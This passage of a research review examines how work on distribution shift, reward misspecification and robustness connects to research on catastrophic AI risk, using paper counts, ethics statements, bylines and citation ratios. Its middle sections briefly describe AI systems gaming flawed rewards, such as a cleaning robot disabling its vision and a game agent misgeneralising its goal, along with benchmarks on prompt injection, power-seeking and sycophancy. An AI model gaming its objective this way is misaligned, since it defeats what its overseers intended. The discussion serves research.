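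Another commenter wanted the post to state its selection criterion more openly and suggested adding citations. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the 200 papers, had about 5,000 citing papers on Google Scholar. The students replied that every sample of this kind reflects opinion. They had considered citations, but found it hard to adjust for a paper's age and thought citations were more ambiguous than co-authorship. That is reasonable for a study of collaboration, but the 5,000 citing papers would be more informative than the canon about the link with robustness research, because nobody chose them for being about safety.

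### Two different percentages

Studies that select papers by topic measure something different from studies that select them by motive, even if both count the same overlap. Suppose concern about catastrophe motivated 1,000 papers across all subjects, including 200 of the 10,000 papers on robustness. Someone who collected papers by motive would find that 20 percent were about robustness, which makes the two literatures look closely connected. Someone who collected papers on robustness, and could somehow learn each author's motive, would find that only 2 percent were motivated by concern about catastrophe.

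Sorting the technical papers in Riedel and Deibel's database by subject could provide an estimate of the first percentage, at least for 2016 to 2020. Estimating the second requires taking a sample of ordinary robustness papers, chosen without regard to motive, and checking what they say about long-term risk.

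## What do papers on distribution shift and reward misspecification say about long-term risk?

No published study appears to count how often papers on distribution shift or reward misspecification mention long-term risk or cite work on it. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* comes closest. It analysed the full texts of its safety papers, but only for links to organisations and funders, and left citation networks to future work. None of its 17 safety subdomains is specifically for distribution shift or reward hacking. Papers on reward hacking are probably spread across subdomains such as alignment training and scalable oversight, and many distribution-shift papers were probably not classified as safety papers.

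Studies of machine-learning papers in general give a rough idea of how often researchers write about consequences of any kind. The bylines of well-known papers add some evidence about particular authors.

### How often influential papers appealed to a social need

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) analysed the 100 most-cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and annotated over 3,500 sentences. They also rated how well each paper connected its project to a need in society. Their results are now historical, since the newest papers are from before ChatGPT and the oldest are from before *Concrete Problems*.

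| Connection to a societal need | Papers (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 68 |
| Stated but not justified | 17 |
| Stated and somewhat justified | 11 |
| Stated and rigorously justified | 4 |

The chest X-ray paper would belong in the second row if its introduction mentioned that accurate diagnosis saves lives and then moved straight to the training method. It would belong in the last row only if it explained in some detail how the method would help patients.

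A second scale covered negative effects. Ninety-eight papers didn't refer to any, one mentioned the possibility, and one discussed it. This result is striking, but it is less relevant here than it looks. The scale seems to be about harm that the research itself might do, whereas a robustness researcher who worries about catastrophe would normally present the work as a remedy. That worry would therefore count as a societal need on the first scale. At most 32 of the 100 papers could have given catastrophe as the need, and most of the 32 presumably gave something more ordinary. (A sentence in a section that nobody annotated would not count.)

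Forty percent of the papers had two annotators. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.60 for societal need and 0.79 for negative effects. The second figure can't mean much, because only two papers were rated above the bottom of the scale.

Birhane and colleagues chose the 100 papers for their influence, because influential papers reflect and shape what the field values. The sample is not random, and they don't claim it is, so ordinary papers could mention societal needs more or less often.

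Generalisation was second only to performance on their list of values, appearing in 89 of the 100 papers. This may be one reason why distribution-shift papers might say little about harm. A researcher whose method works on unfamiliar data already offers something the field prizes and doesn't need to justify the work by discussing accidents. A paper on reward misspecification has to describe behaviour that somebody didn't want, which brings it a little closer to the subject of harm, though that behaviour may only be poor play in a video game.

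Birhane and colleagues also tried automatic methods, but found that keyword searches and basic classifiers missed subtly expressed values and favoured obvious ones. Concern about catastrophe may well be expressed subtly, as it is in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*.

A more recent study, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), follows several fields of computer science over time. It uses only abstracts, where researchers have little room to explain why they chose a problem. The paper suggests extending the analysis to introductions and full papers, and testing whether values are correlated with citations and funding. The extended study would be more useful for studying motives.

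### When a conference required authors to discuss consequences

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a broader impact statement covering its possible societal consequences, good and bad. The organisers dropped the separate statement a year later. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) collected the 2020 statements from all 1,898 accepted papers.

Most authors complied, but their statements were short, with a median length of 138 words. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words. Ashurst and colleagues counted every statement of more than 60 words as an attempt to answer and judged the 361 shorter ones by hand. They classified 185 papers, about 10 percent, as opt-outs, though 45 of these were ambiguous. The opt-out rate was 25 percent for theory papers and 2 percent for application papers.

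The researchers then counted how often individual words occurred. A word that occurs 202 times can appear in at most 202 statements, so these counts also set an upper limit on the share of statements that contain each word.

| Word | Occurrences | Highest possible share of statements |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 403 | 21% |
| Robust | 309 | 16% |
| Adversarial | 296 | 16% |
| Robustness | 260 | 14% |
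| Risk | 254 | 13% |
| Fairness | 243 | 13% |
| Safety | 202 | 11% |

The researchers listed the 30 most frequent words that they considered related to societal impact, and "safety" came last. "Existential", "catastrophic" and "extinction" are not on the list, so each occurred at most 202 times, in no more than 11 percent of the statements. The true shares may be close to zero. The dataset is public, but no one seems to have published a search of it for these words.

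The robustness figures also need some care, partly because "adversarial" appears in "generative adversarial network", the name of a popular method for producing images.

Ashurst and colleagues compare their results with those of Nanayakkara and colleagues, who analysed a sample of 300 statements qualitatively. Robustness and reliability came up in 21 percent of that sample, behind bias (24 percent) and ahead of privacy (19 percent). Ashurst and colleagues also list the environment, interpretability and labour as themes from the study. None of these themes is about catastrophe, though mentions of it could easily have been too rare to form a theme.

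About 63 of the 300 statements discussed robustness or reliability. This is evidence that many researchers saw unreliable models as a problem for society, but the problem they had in mind could be a misread scan rather than a catastrophe. "Medical" was the most frequent word for an application area in the full set of statements. If the X-ray team had written that its method would make diagnosis more dependable in hospitals with older scanners, its statement would have fitted the robustness and reliability theme.

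The rules didn't exclude long-term risk, but some authors interpreted them narrowly enough to leave it out. Ashurst and colleagues found that some statements covered only immediate impacts, such as those within the next six months, and others covered only effects on the authors' own technical field. They also suggest that researchers may have an incentive to discuss minor risks, or risks that don't threaten their own interests or their employer's. In a survey they cite, the vast majority of authors spent less than two hours on the statement, and nearly half spent less than one.

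Even with these problems, the statements show that whether researchers discuss negative effects depends heavily on whether they are asked to consider consequences. Only two of the 100 papers that Birhane and colleagues analysed mentioned negative effects, while 80 percent of the 2020 statements contained a synonym of "negative". That is a crude measure, as Ashurst and colleagues admit, and the two sets of papers differ in several ways, but the gap is so large that the requirement must explain a good part of it. Many researchers evidently had thoughts about consequences but would not have put them in a paper without the requirement. The same could be true of long-term risk, which no conference in these studies specifically asked about.

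### Checklists and ready-made sentences

NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a paper on how similar language models' open-ended answers are, includes a recent version. Authors must state whether their paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts, and the response in *Artificial Hivemind* is a reference to an appendix. The guidelines include disinformation, surveillance, unfair decisions, privacy and security as examples of negative impacts, and a note that many papers will be foundational research with no particular application. The X-ray team could truthfully answer "yes" because of a paragraph on patient privacy, so an analyst would learn nothing about long-term risk by counting the answers.

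Another conference template requires an impact statement but lets authors use a ready-made sentence if the implications of their work are already well established. In it, they acknowledge many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The impact statement in *Tool-Genesis* (2026), which tests whether language models can create their own software tools, consists of the template's instructions, apparently left in by mistake.

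This ready-made sentence makes full-text word counts misleading. A search for "societal consequences" would return *Tool-Genesis* and every other paper that contains the sentence, including those whose authors gave the question no thought. Researchers can also submit identical statements whether they are terrified of superintelligence or have never heard of it.

*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) provides the most recent figures. It examines the checklist answers that organisers published for 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, a natural language processing conference. One of the 23 questions asked whether authors discussed the potential risks of their work. In the main track, 53 percent of authors dismissed such risks or the work's social impact.

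The other 47 percent may not have discussed risk seriously, since authors fill in the checklist themselves and Jinnath and Zhao found signs of carelessness. About 6 percent of checklists contained logical contradictions, and 44.9 percent of the explanations for answering "no" were poor, often because they were very short or empty. Jinnath and Zhao also cite an earlier analysis in which papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates, which gives authors a reason to answer "yes".

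The difference between the 98 percent of papers that mentioned no negative effects and the 53 percent that dismissed risk does not show a trend. Birhane and colleagues read famous machine-learning papers that did not have to include a discussion of harm, while Jinnath and Zhao counted answers to a direct question in a different field. "Potential risks" could also mean almost anything, including embarrassing errors by a translation system. Neither study isolates papers on distribution shift or reward misspecification, so the rates in those literatures could be quite different.

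Jinnath and Zhao also found that authors tend to separate their answers to ethics questions from the main body of the paper. If authors treat long-term risk the same way, a coder who reads only the abstract and introduction will miss many mentions of it. A mention near the end of a paper may also be weaker evidence of motive than one in the introduction, since the authors may have written it only because a conference asked them to.

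### Who wrote eight well-known papers

Individual papers can show differences between the two literatures that general base rates can't. The eight papers below illustrate these differences but are not a sample of either literature. The comparison covers their subjects and authors, but not whether each paper cites *Concrete Problems* or discusses catastrophe, which would require coding the full texts and reference lists.

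Four of the papers are about distribution shift. In "Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" (2019), Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich tested image classifiers on pictures degraded by noise, blur and simulated weather. "Invariant Risk Minimization" (2019), by Martin Arjovsky and colleagues, proposed a way to make models rely on patterns that hold in every training setting, since a model that has mostly seen cows in green pastures may fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

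"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" (2020), by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, compared many such methods and found that ordinary training, when carefully tuned, did about as well. The fourth paper, "WILDS" (2020), by Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, collected datasets with real-world shifts, including one of tissue slides from different hospitals. The data from the X-ray paper would fit well in this collection.

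The other four are usually grouped with reward misspecification. In "The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents of different abilities on flawed rewards. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one, and the change was sometimes abrupt. In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a language model is optimized too strongly for a learned reward.

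"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (2022), by Joar Skalse and colleagues, is more mathematical. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and *J*(*r*, π) is the average total reward that policy π earns under reward *r*. A proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

*J*(proxy, π′) > *J*(proxy, π) while *J*(true, π′) < *J*(true, π).

A proxy reward is hackable if an agent can switch to a policy that scores better on the proxy but worse on the true objective. An office-cleaning robot does this when it disables its own vision so that it sees no mess. Skalse and colleagues proved that, apart from trivial cases, every proxy is hackable if the agent can choose from all possible policies, including stochastic ones. The theorem applies equally to a cleaning robot and a superintelligence, so it could be relevant to catastrophic risk regardless of what Skalse and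 colleagues wrote about that risk.

The last paper is "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2022), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

The bylines of these papers can be compared with those of *Concrete Problems*, *ARCHES*, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, all discussed earlier.

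| Paper | Group | Author shared with the four documents |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Dietterich | Distribution shift | Dan Hendrycks |
| Arjovsky and colleagues | Distribution shift | None |
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | Distribution shift | None |
| Koh and colleagues | Distribution shift | None |
| Pan and colleagues | Reward misspecification | Jacob Steinhardt |
| Gao and colleagues | Reward misspecification | John Schulman |
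| Skalse and colleagues | Reward misspecification | David Krueger |
| Langosco and colleagues | Reward misspecification | David Krueger |

Steinhardt and Schulman co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and Krueger co-wrote *ARCHES*. All four reward papers therefore share an author with work motivated at least partly by long-term concern, while only one of the distribution-shift papers does. If the reward papers turn out to cite *Concrete Problems* more often, that might simply be because people cite themselves and their colleagues. Employers may matter too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton were at OpenAI, which was founded with advanced AI in mind, whereas Lopez-Paz worked at Facebook's AI laboratory.

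This result doesn't conflict with Toner and Acharya's impression that much reward-learning research had other motives, because they looked mostly at research on robots that learn from people.

The contrast is also weaker than it looks in the table. The papers come from fewer than eight independent teams, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also co-wrote "Invariant Risk Minimization", and Krueger co-wrote two of the reward papers. People who follow AI safety are likely to think first of reward-hacking papers by people they know. A search for every paper in which an agent exploits a flawed score might well find many authors with no connection to the four documents.

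Classifying the papers is also a problem. Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, which was what they wanted, so strictly speaking the reward was not misspecified. The agent learned the wrong goal because the coin never moved in training, and the failure appeared only under distribution shift. Moving this paper to the distribution-shift group would give that group two papers with a shared author and three without.

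The paper by Hendrycks and Dietterich is just as hard to classify. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh chose highly cited examples of each type of risk, and they listed what is almost certainly this benchmark under "noise and outliers" rather than "non-stationary distributions", their category for unfamiliar inputs and changing environments. Anyone using their categories to collect papers on distribution shift would miss this paper, the only one of the four with a shared author.

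Publication dates could also explain part of any difference in how the two groups of papers discuss long-term risk. The distribution-shift papers are from 2019 and 2020, while the reward papers are all from 2022, when researchers were more used to being asked about societal consequences. A fairer comparison would match papers by year and conference.

None of the eight is recent. In 2022, safety papers were still only 1.0 percent of those accepted at the three conferences covered by *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. Much of the later growth came from outside the established safety organisations, so the small group of people who wrote the older reward papers may not represent those who write about reward hacking now.

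Other ties can also be missing from bylines. The same project checked acknowledgements and found that 120 of its safety papers credited Open Philanthropy, while ten credited the next most common philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund. If a student with such a grant wrote a paper on distribution shift with colleagues who had never thought about catastrophe, the acknowledgements might be the only sign of the connection.

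## What does a citation, or its absence, show about relevance?

Most of the evidence so far concerns whether robustness researchers engage with catastrophic risk, not whether their results reduce it. Either can be true without the other. Suppose the team behind the chest X-ray paper thinks only about hospitals. Ten years later, an AI company uses the team's training method to keep a monitoring system accurate on unfamiliar inputs, and the system detects a dangerous AI agent in time. The paper has then helped prevent a catastrophe that the team never considered. Another team might engage with catastrophic risk without reducing it, if its paper opens with three pages on human extinction but proposes a defence against adversarial examples that someone breaks within a month.

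### Robustness as a seatbelt

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika credit robustness research with lowering vulnerability. Their risk equation multiplies vulnerability by hazard and exposure, though the multiplication only means that the factors interact. In their example of a car crash, driving more slowly reduces the hazard, choosing safer roads reduces exposure, and wearing a seatbelt reduces vulnerability. Like a seatbelt, robustness research helps a system withstand attacks and unusual situations but doesn't make them rarer.

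They measure reliability in "nines". If a system succeeds with probability *p*, its number of nines is

*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*)

so 90 percent is one nine and 99.99 percent is four. Many products reach a level of reliability beyond which the remaining risk is acceptable. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that existential risk has no such level because a single failure would be permanent. Each extra nine makes that failure ten times less likely. On this argument, robustness research would still be valuable long after a company's customers were satisfied.

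They also think it is simplistic to demand that every project reduce risk directly. Research can help by improving a field's safety culture, making safety features cheaper, or having a method ready when a crisis makes people willing to use it. This is a sensible account of how accidents happen, but it makes it hard to refute the claim that any given paper helps, because almost any paper on robustness could have improved someone's safety culture a little.

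### A risk sheet for someone else's paper

Hendrycks and Mazeika also designed a questionnaire, the "x-risk sheet", for analysing how a paper affects existential risk, and filled it out for five papers. One was "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", which Aleksander Madry and colleagues had released in 2017, five years earlier. That paper made adversarial training a standard defence. The method solves this problem:

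min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

Here *x* is an input, *y* is its correct label, θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and *L* measures the model's error. The inner part finds the most damaging change δ an attacker could make within the size limit ε. The outer part adjusts the model to do as well as possible despite that change.

The sheet's first question is how the work is intended to reduce existential risks. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that a powerful AI system pursuing a proxy objective is like an attacker with full access to a model, because it will search for behaviour that exploits every flaw in the proxy. If developers could train the proxy against such an attacker, it might have fewer flaws. In their worst case, an AI system with great power over human lives games an objective that nobody made robust. They concede that the small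 changes in Madry's method may have no counterpart in objectives, but they think the method could carry over if someone found a suitable way to measure distance.

In the original paper, Madry's team gave a different reason for the work, which was that classifiers are becoming central to security-critical systems such as autonomous cars, face recognition and malware detection. Hendrycks and Mazeika added the rationale about existential risk later. They wrote the sheet's answers in the first person plural, as though Madry's team were speaking, so a coder who relied on the sheet for stated motives would credit that team with a motive that isn't in its paper. At least two of the other sheets cover papers that Hendrycks and Mazeika helped to write, and one of these is probably the outlier-detection paper that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tagged.

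A later rationale can still be correct, but this one depends on whether a defence against small changes to images would also protect an objective against a system that can act in the world. Neither the 2017 paper nor the sheet includes a test of this.

The sheet also includes a reason for doubt. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and makes training more expensive. Hendrycks and Mazeika count this partly in the method's favour, because it shows the gain in safety isn't just a by-product of a more capable model. But they say these drawbacks are why most real-world image classifiers don't use the method, and they tick the box for work that is sensitive to competitive pressure. According to their guidance, a tick there is evidence that a method won't be viable unless regulations require it.

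A sheet for the X-ray paper would be easy to fill out, because the list of hazards includes AI systems that misgeneralise. The paper would do worse on the questions about capabilities, since recovering lost accuracy is progress in classification, one of the general goals the questionnaire asks about. These questions help somewhat to distinguish between papers, but the rationale alone helps very little.

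### Critch's low rating for robustness

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, examines 29 research directions for their potential to help humanity survive. Critch and Krueger expect many of the directions to attract people for reasons unrelated to extinction, so they agree that a researcher's motive doesn't determine whether the research is useful. But they also discuss possible bad side effects of every direction. One danger they describe is that a technique could work on present-day systems but fail on more powerful ones, leaving people with a false sense of security.

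Critch was blunter about robustness in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). He scored ten areas on a scale he called entirely subjective. These are six of them.

| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1/10 | 5/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
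| Preference learning | 1/10 | 5/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4/10 | 6/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 | 3/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |

Out-of-distribution robustness is robustness to distribution shift, and preference learning is much the same as reward learning. The two areas closest to distribution shift and reward misspecification therefore have the lowest helpfulness scores.

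Critch gave two reasons for the low score for robustness. He expected companies to use progress in this area mainly to deploy more AI systems, and to deploy them faster, which he thought was dangerous because it left less time to agree on international treaties. He also thought that people in the area seldom reflected at length on society and human values, so the field as a whole failed to see the consequences of the technology it would help build. He made a similar argument about preference learning, which he expected companies to use to make products that people want and advertisements that they click on.

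If his second reason is right, engagement with catastrophic risk influences the effects of research, because a field that never discusses catastrophe will tend to solve the wrong version of the problem. The paper he considered most valuable in this area was Thomas Dietterich's "Robust artificial intelligence and robust human organizations" (2018), which he admitted wasn't really about distribution shift. It had eight citations at the time, so in this case a citation count was a poor guide to what one specialist in existential risk found useful.

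Critch gave the research area a low score but did not dismiss the problem. He imagines society performing a million risky operations, such as deploying an AI system in a new setting. To be just 55 percent sure that none of them leads to disaster, people need to be about 99.99994 percent sure of each one (0.9999994^1,000,000 ≈ 0.55). It is hard to know from a thousand tests that an operation is safe to perform a million times while conditions keep changing. Critch describes this as a special case of distribution shift.

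Critch's disagreement with Hendrycks and Mazeika is largely about incentives. He thought robustness would never be neglected, because technology companies can't sell unreliable products. That seems right for failures that customers notice. It is less convincing for a failure that happens once in ten million uses and harms everyone, since a company may stop improving its system well before it is 99.9999% reliable. Even if companies stop too early, research that helps them reach 99.9% might still do harm by speeding up deployment. Neither point depends on what robustness researchers cite.

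### Do safety benchmarks measure more than capability?

A related doubt is that work presented as safety research may only make models better in general. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested many safety benchmarks for this, using a large-scale version of a check that two of its co-authors, Hendrycks and Mazeika, had recommended in 2022.

The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, and calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of test scores that varies most across the models. It accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the scores. They used each model's value on this component as its capabilities score. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are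 identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Avoiding power-seeking in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.46 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |

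The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so the first three benchmarks behave like further tests of ability. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when someone presents a gain in capability as progress on safety. More capable models did worse on the last two benchmarks.

Calibration is closer to robustness. A calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it claims 70 percent confidence, and *Concrete Problems* called for models that could detect when they were performing badly. Calibration in language models had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on one standard measure, the Brier score, but 0.20 on another, root-mean-square calibration error. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a model can improve its score without becoming better calibrated.

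Ren and colleagues give robustness to distribution shift as an example of research that tries to fix flaws in current systems, and warn that such work may not be distinct enough from general capability. But they also cite methods that made models much more robust without necessarily making them more capable. Their test can't show whether a property matters for catastrophic risk. A property could be essential and still improve with every new model, in which case it would need little dedicated research. They also point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

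Later studies found that the answer depends on the measure and sometimes on the sample. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one benchmark, a model judges whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model correctly judged harmless correlated with MMLU at only 0.16, down from 0.85 with the first nine models.

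Another of the benchmarks tests a modern kind of adversarial robustness: resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. Wang and colleagues list results for 18 models on this test and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and the two rankings correlate at about 0.3. That is below the 0.4 that Ren and colleagues treated as low, but with so few models the underlying correlation could plausibly be zero or above 0.5.

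*PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between general capability and safety, measured by how rarely models showed dangerous tendencies. It measured capability with ratings from LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had treated the same leaderboard as an alignment benchmark, which supports their complaint about labels. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those sharing a safety label ranked models much less consistently than those sharing a capability label. Safety may have several dimensions, so this inconsistency doesn't mean that the safety benchmarks are badly made. But it does make a good score on one safety benchmark weak evidence about the others, and even weaker evidence about catastrophe.

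### Safety without reference to extinction

Some researchers would object to judging robustness work by its relevance to catastrophe at all. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the Safety Conception, on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment", whatever the size of those harms. They argue that many people in the field would accept this definition but in practice treat work on bias or privacy as marginal, and that everyone would do better to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits.

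Their conclusion resembles the pluralism of *AI Safety for Everyone*, though they deny that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. On their definition, the X-ray paper is safety research if the team wanted to protect patients, but perhaps not if it only wanted a better score. Motive therefore still matters, but it need not be concern about catastrophe.

This is a reasonable way to draw the boundaries of a field, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that boundaries matter in practice because they influence what researchers read, who works with whom, and whom governments consult. But a funder who judges projects on their merits still needs to know how much harm each would prevent. Someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility will also want to know how much each project would reduce that risk, however the field is defined.

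Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, question the original paper's technical framing by comparing three of its five problems with real cases. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, failed to identify a woman crossing outside a crosswalk and killed her. US accident investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture", although the software error sounds like a robustness failure. The operator was looking at a phone, and Uber's managers rarely used their system for checking on operators. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the car didn't distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky, and the investigators put much of the blame on the driver's overreliance on the automation.

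Raji and Dobbe's medical case is closer to distribution shift. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on an advice tool built with IBM's Watson. In 2018 a new drug changed the guidelines for treating lung cancer after a trial with 55 patients, four of whom had that disease. Doctors could revise their practice on this evidence, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. Raji and Dobbe conclude that investigators rarely attribute such failures to a technical malfunction alone, and that safety research should consider engineering practice and the people a system affects.

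These few cases were chosen to fit the definitions, so they can't show how often technical failures matter. Uber's car might have stopped despite the company's safety culture if it had recognised the pedestrian. Still, the cases are good evidence that a robust model can be only one part of a safe system. Hendrycks and Mazeika say much the same, and quote a safety engineer's view that safety culture is the most important thing to fix. The parties disagree less about accidents than about whether lessons from cars and hospitals carry over to systems where there might be no second attempt.

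### Unstated motives and habitual citations

Even as evidence of engagement, citations can mislead in both directions. Researchers may worry about catastrophe but not mention it in their papers. *ARCHES* suggests several reasons. Work relevant to extinction usually also applies to smaller problems, which make more concrete examples. Computer scientists have had no tradition of writing about the harm their work might do, and science fiction has made the subject embarrassing for some academics. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* leaves out a full discussion of existential risk, but Hendrycks and a co-author later presented many of the same research areas from that perspective on the Effective Altruism Forum. Someone rating the two texts for stated motivation would score them very differently, although much of the technical content is the same and Hendrycks helped write both.

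Researchers may also cite work on risk because papers like theirs usually do. Studies of other fields suggest that such perfunctory citations are common. In "Some Results on the Function and Quality of Citations" (1975), Michael Moravcsik and Poovanalingam Murugesan classified the references in 30 physics papers and judged 41 percent of them perfunctory. In "Identifying Meaningful Citations" (2015), Marco Valenzuela, Vu Ha and Oren Etzioni examined 465 citations in computational linguistics, a field much closer to machine learning. Only about 15 percent were important, meaning that the citing paper used or extended the earlier work.

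Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues surveyed researchers about 17,154 citations they had made in 15 fields, and reported the results in "How Status of Research Papers Affects the Way They Are Read and Cited" (2022). The researchers said that in 54 percent of cases the cited paper had little or no influence on them. Citations of the most highly cited papers were two to three times as likely to reflect substantial influence. *Concrete Problems* is very highly cited, so the share of its citations that reflect little or no influence may be below 54 percent. But the paper could influence a researcher's view of distribution shift without leading them to think about catastrophic risk.

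An invented example shows how the two errors combine. Suppose concern about catastrophe motivated 50 of 1,000 robustness papers. Twenty of these cite a paper on catastrophic risk, and the other 30 lack the citation because it was left out to suit reviewers. Of the remaining 950 papers, 38 cite such a paper out of habit. If a paper has the citation, the chance that concern about catastrophe motivated it rises from 5 percent to 34 percent (20 out of 58). If the citation is missing, the chance falls only to about 3 percent (30 out of 942). An analyst who counted citing papers would report 58, close to the true figure of 50, even though 38 of the 58 had no such motive.

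### Using publication data to set priorities

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend choosing research problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability. In their rough ratings, adversarial robustness scores three out of three for importance, two for tractability and one for neglectedness. Publication data are most useful for judging neglectedness. CSET's cluster of 4,406 papers, almost all about adversarial examples, is consistent with the low neglectedness score. Counts of papers on distribution shift could test Critch's forecast that the topic would be even less neglected by 2030. But a heavily studied area can still neglect the problems that matter for catastrophe. For example, thousands of papers on altered images might include very few on making an objective robust to a powerful optimiser.

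Low engagement with catastrophic risk can also help a funder decide what to support. If most robustness researchers are thinking about hospitals and cars, they will probably continue without money from people worried about extinction. A funder with that worry might achieve more by funding work that ordinary applications give researchers little reason to do, such as making objectives robust or raising reliability from 99.99% to 99.9999%. High engagement would weaken this argument, because some of the research might then depend on concern about extinction.

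Publication data are much weaker evidence of importance, because they don't show how much the risk would fall if the research succeeded. When a paper on advanced AI cites a robustness method, that at least suggests somebody found the method useful. Experiments would provide stronger evidence, for example by testing whether adversarial training stops an agent from exploiting a learned reward.

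## How could the link be measured directly?

To measure the link directly, researchers would need to sample robustness papers without regard to their views on catastrophe, separately collect work on catastrophic risk, and count the citations and discussion that connect the two. No published study appears to have done all three, but researchers in other areas have already tested most of the methods.

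### Four corpora and a rule for overlaps

The research team would collect papers on distribution shift, reward misspecification, adversarial robustness and catastrophic risk separately, because merging them under "AI safety", as *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* did, would hide any link between them. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of 69,290 papers, comes closer to a usable scheme, with one class for frontier AI and misalignment and another for reliability, truthfulness and explainability. But it puts work on generalisation in a leftover class with work on efficiency, so the chest X-ray paper could end up there or under reliability. It also leaves out workshop papers. A corpus on catastrophic risk should include workshop papers and preprints, since much of the writing on the subject never appears in a journal or at a main conference.

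For the technical corpora, the team would search for terms from the safety literature and terms that ordinary engineers use, such as "covariate shift" and "domain generalisation". It could then check what share of the relevant papers cited in a good survey on each topic appeared in the search results. The team must not select papers based on whether they mention catastrophe.

The team could also build a corpus by starting from a few known papers and following citations outward. *Seed-based information retrieval in networks of research publications* (2024) tested several ways of doing this against published systematic reviews, and a combination of citation methods did better than the best single method. This approach is risky here because the team wants to measure citations between corpora. If it found risk papers by following references from robustness papers, it would collect only the ones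 that robustness researchers cite. It should therefore follow citations only within a subject and use each paper's text to decide whether the paper belongs in the corpus.

Some papers belong to two corpora, and the team should decide how to treat them before counting anything. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is the most important case. If it were in both the distribution-shift corpus and the risk corpus, its references would count as links between the two. A reasonable rule is to list such papers separately and report each result twice, once with them counted as risk papers and once without them. Thousands of papers cite *Concrete Problems*, so the two results could differ greatly.

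### How many citations would chance produce?

Suppose the team finds 1,000 papers on distribution shift, which make 40,000 references in total. Sixty of these are to papers in the risk corpus. Whether 60 is a lot depends on how much risk literature there is to cite. If the risk corpus forms 0.5 percent of the comparable literature, references chosen at random would include 40,000 × 0.005 = 200 risk papers. The observed-to-expected citation ratio is

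*R* = observed citations / expected citations = 60 / 200 = 0.3

A ratio of 1 would match chance, so these papers cite work on catastrophic risk less than a third as often as expected from the size of that literature.

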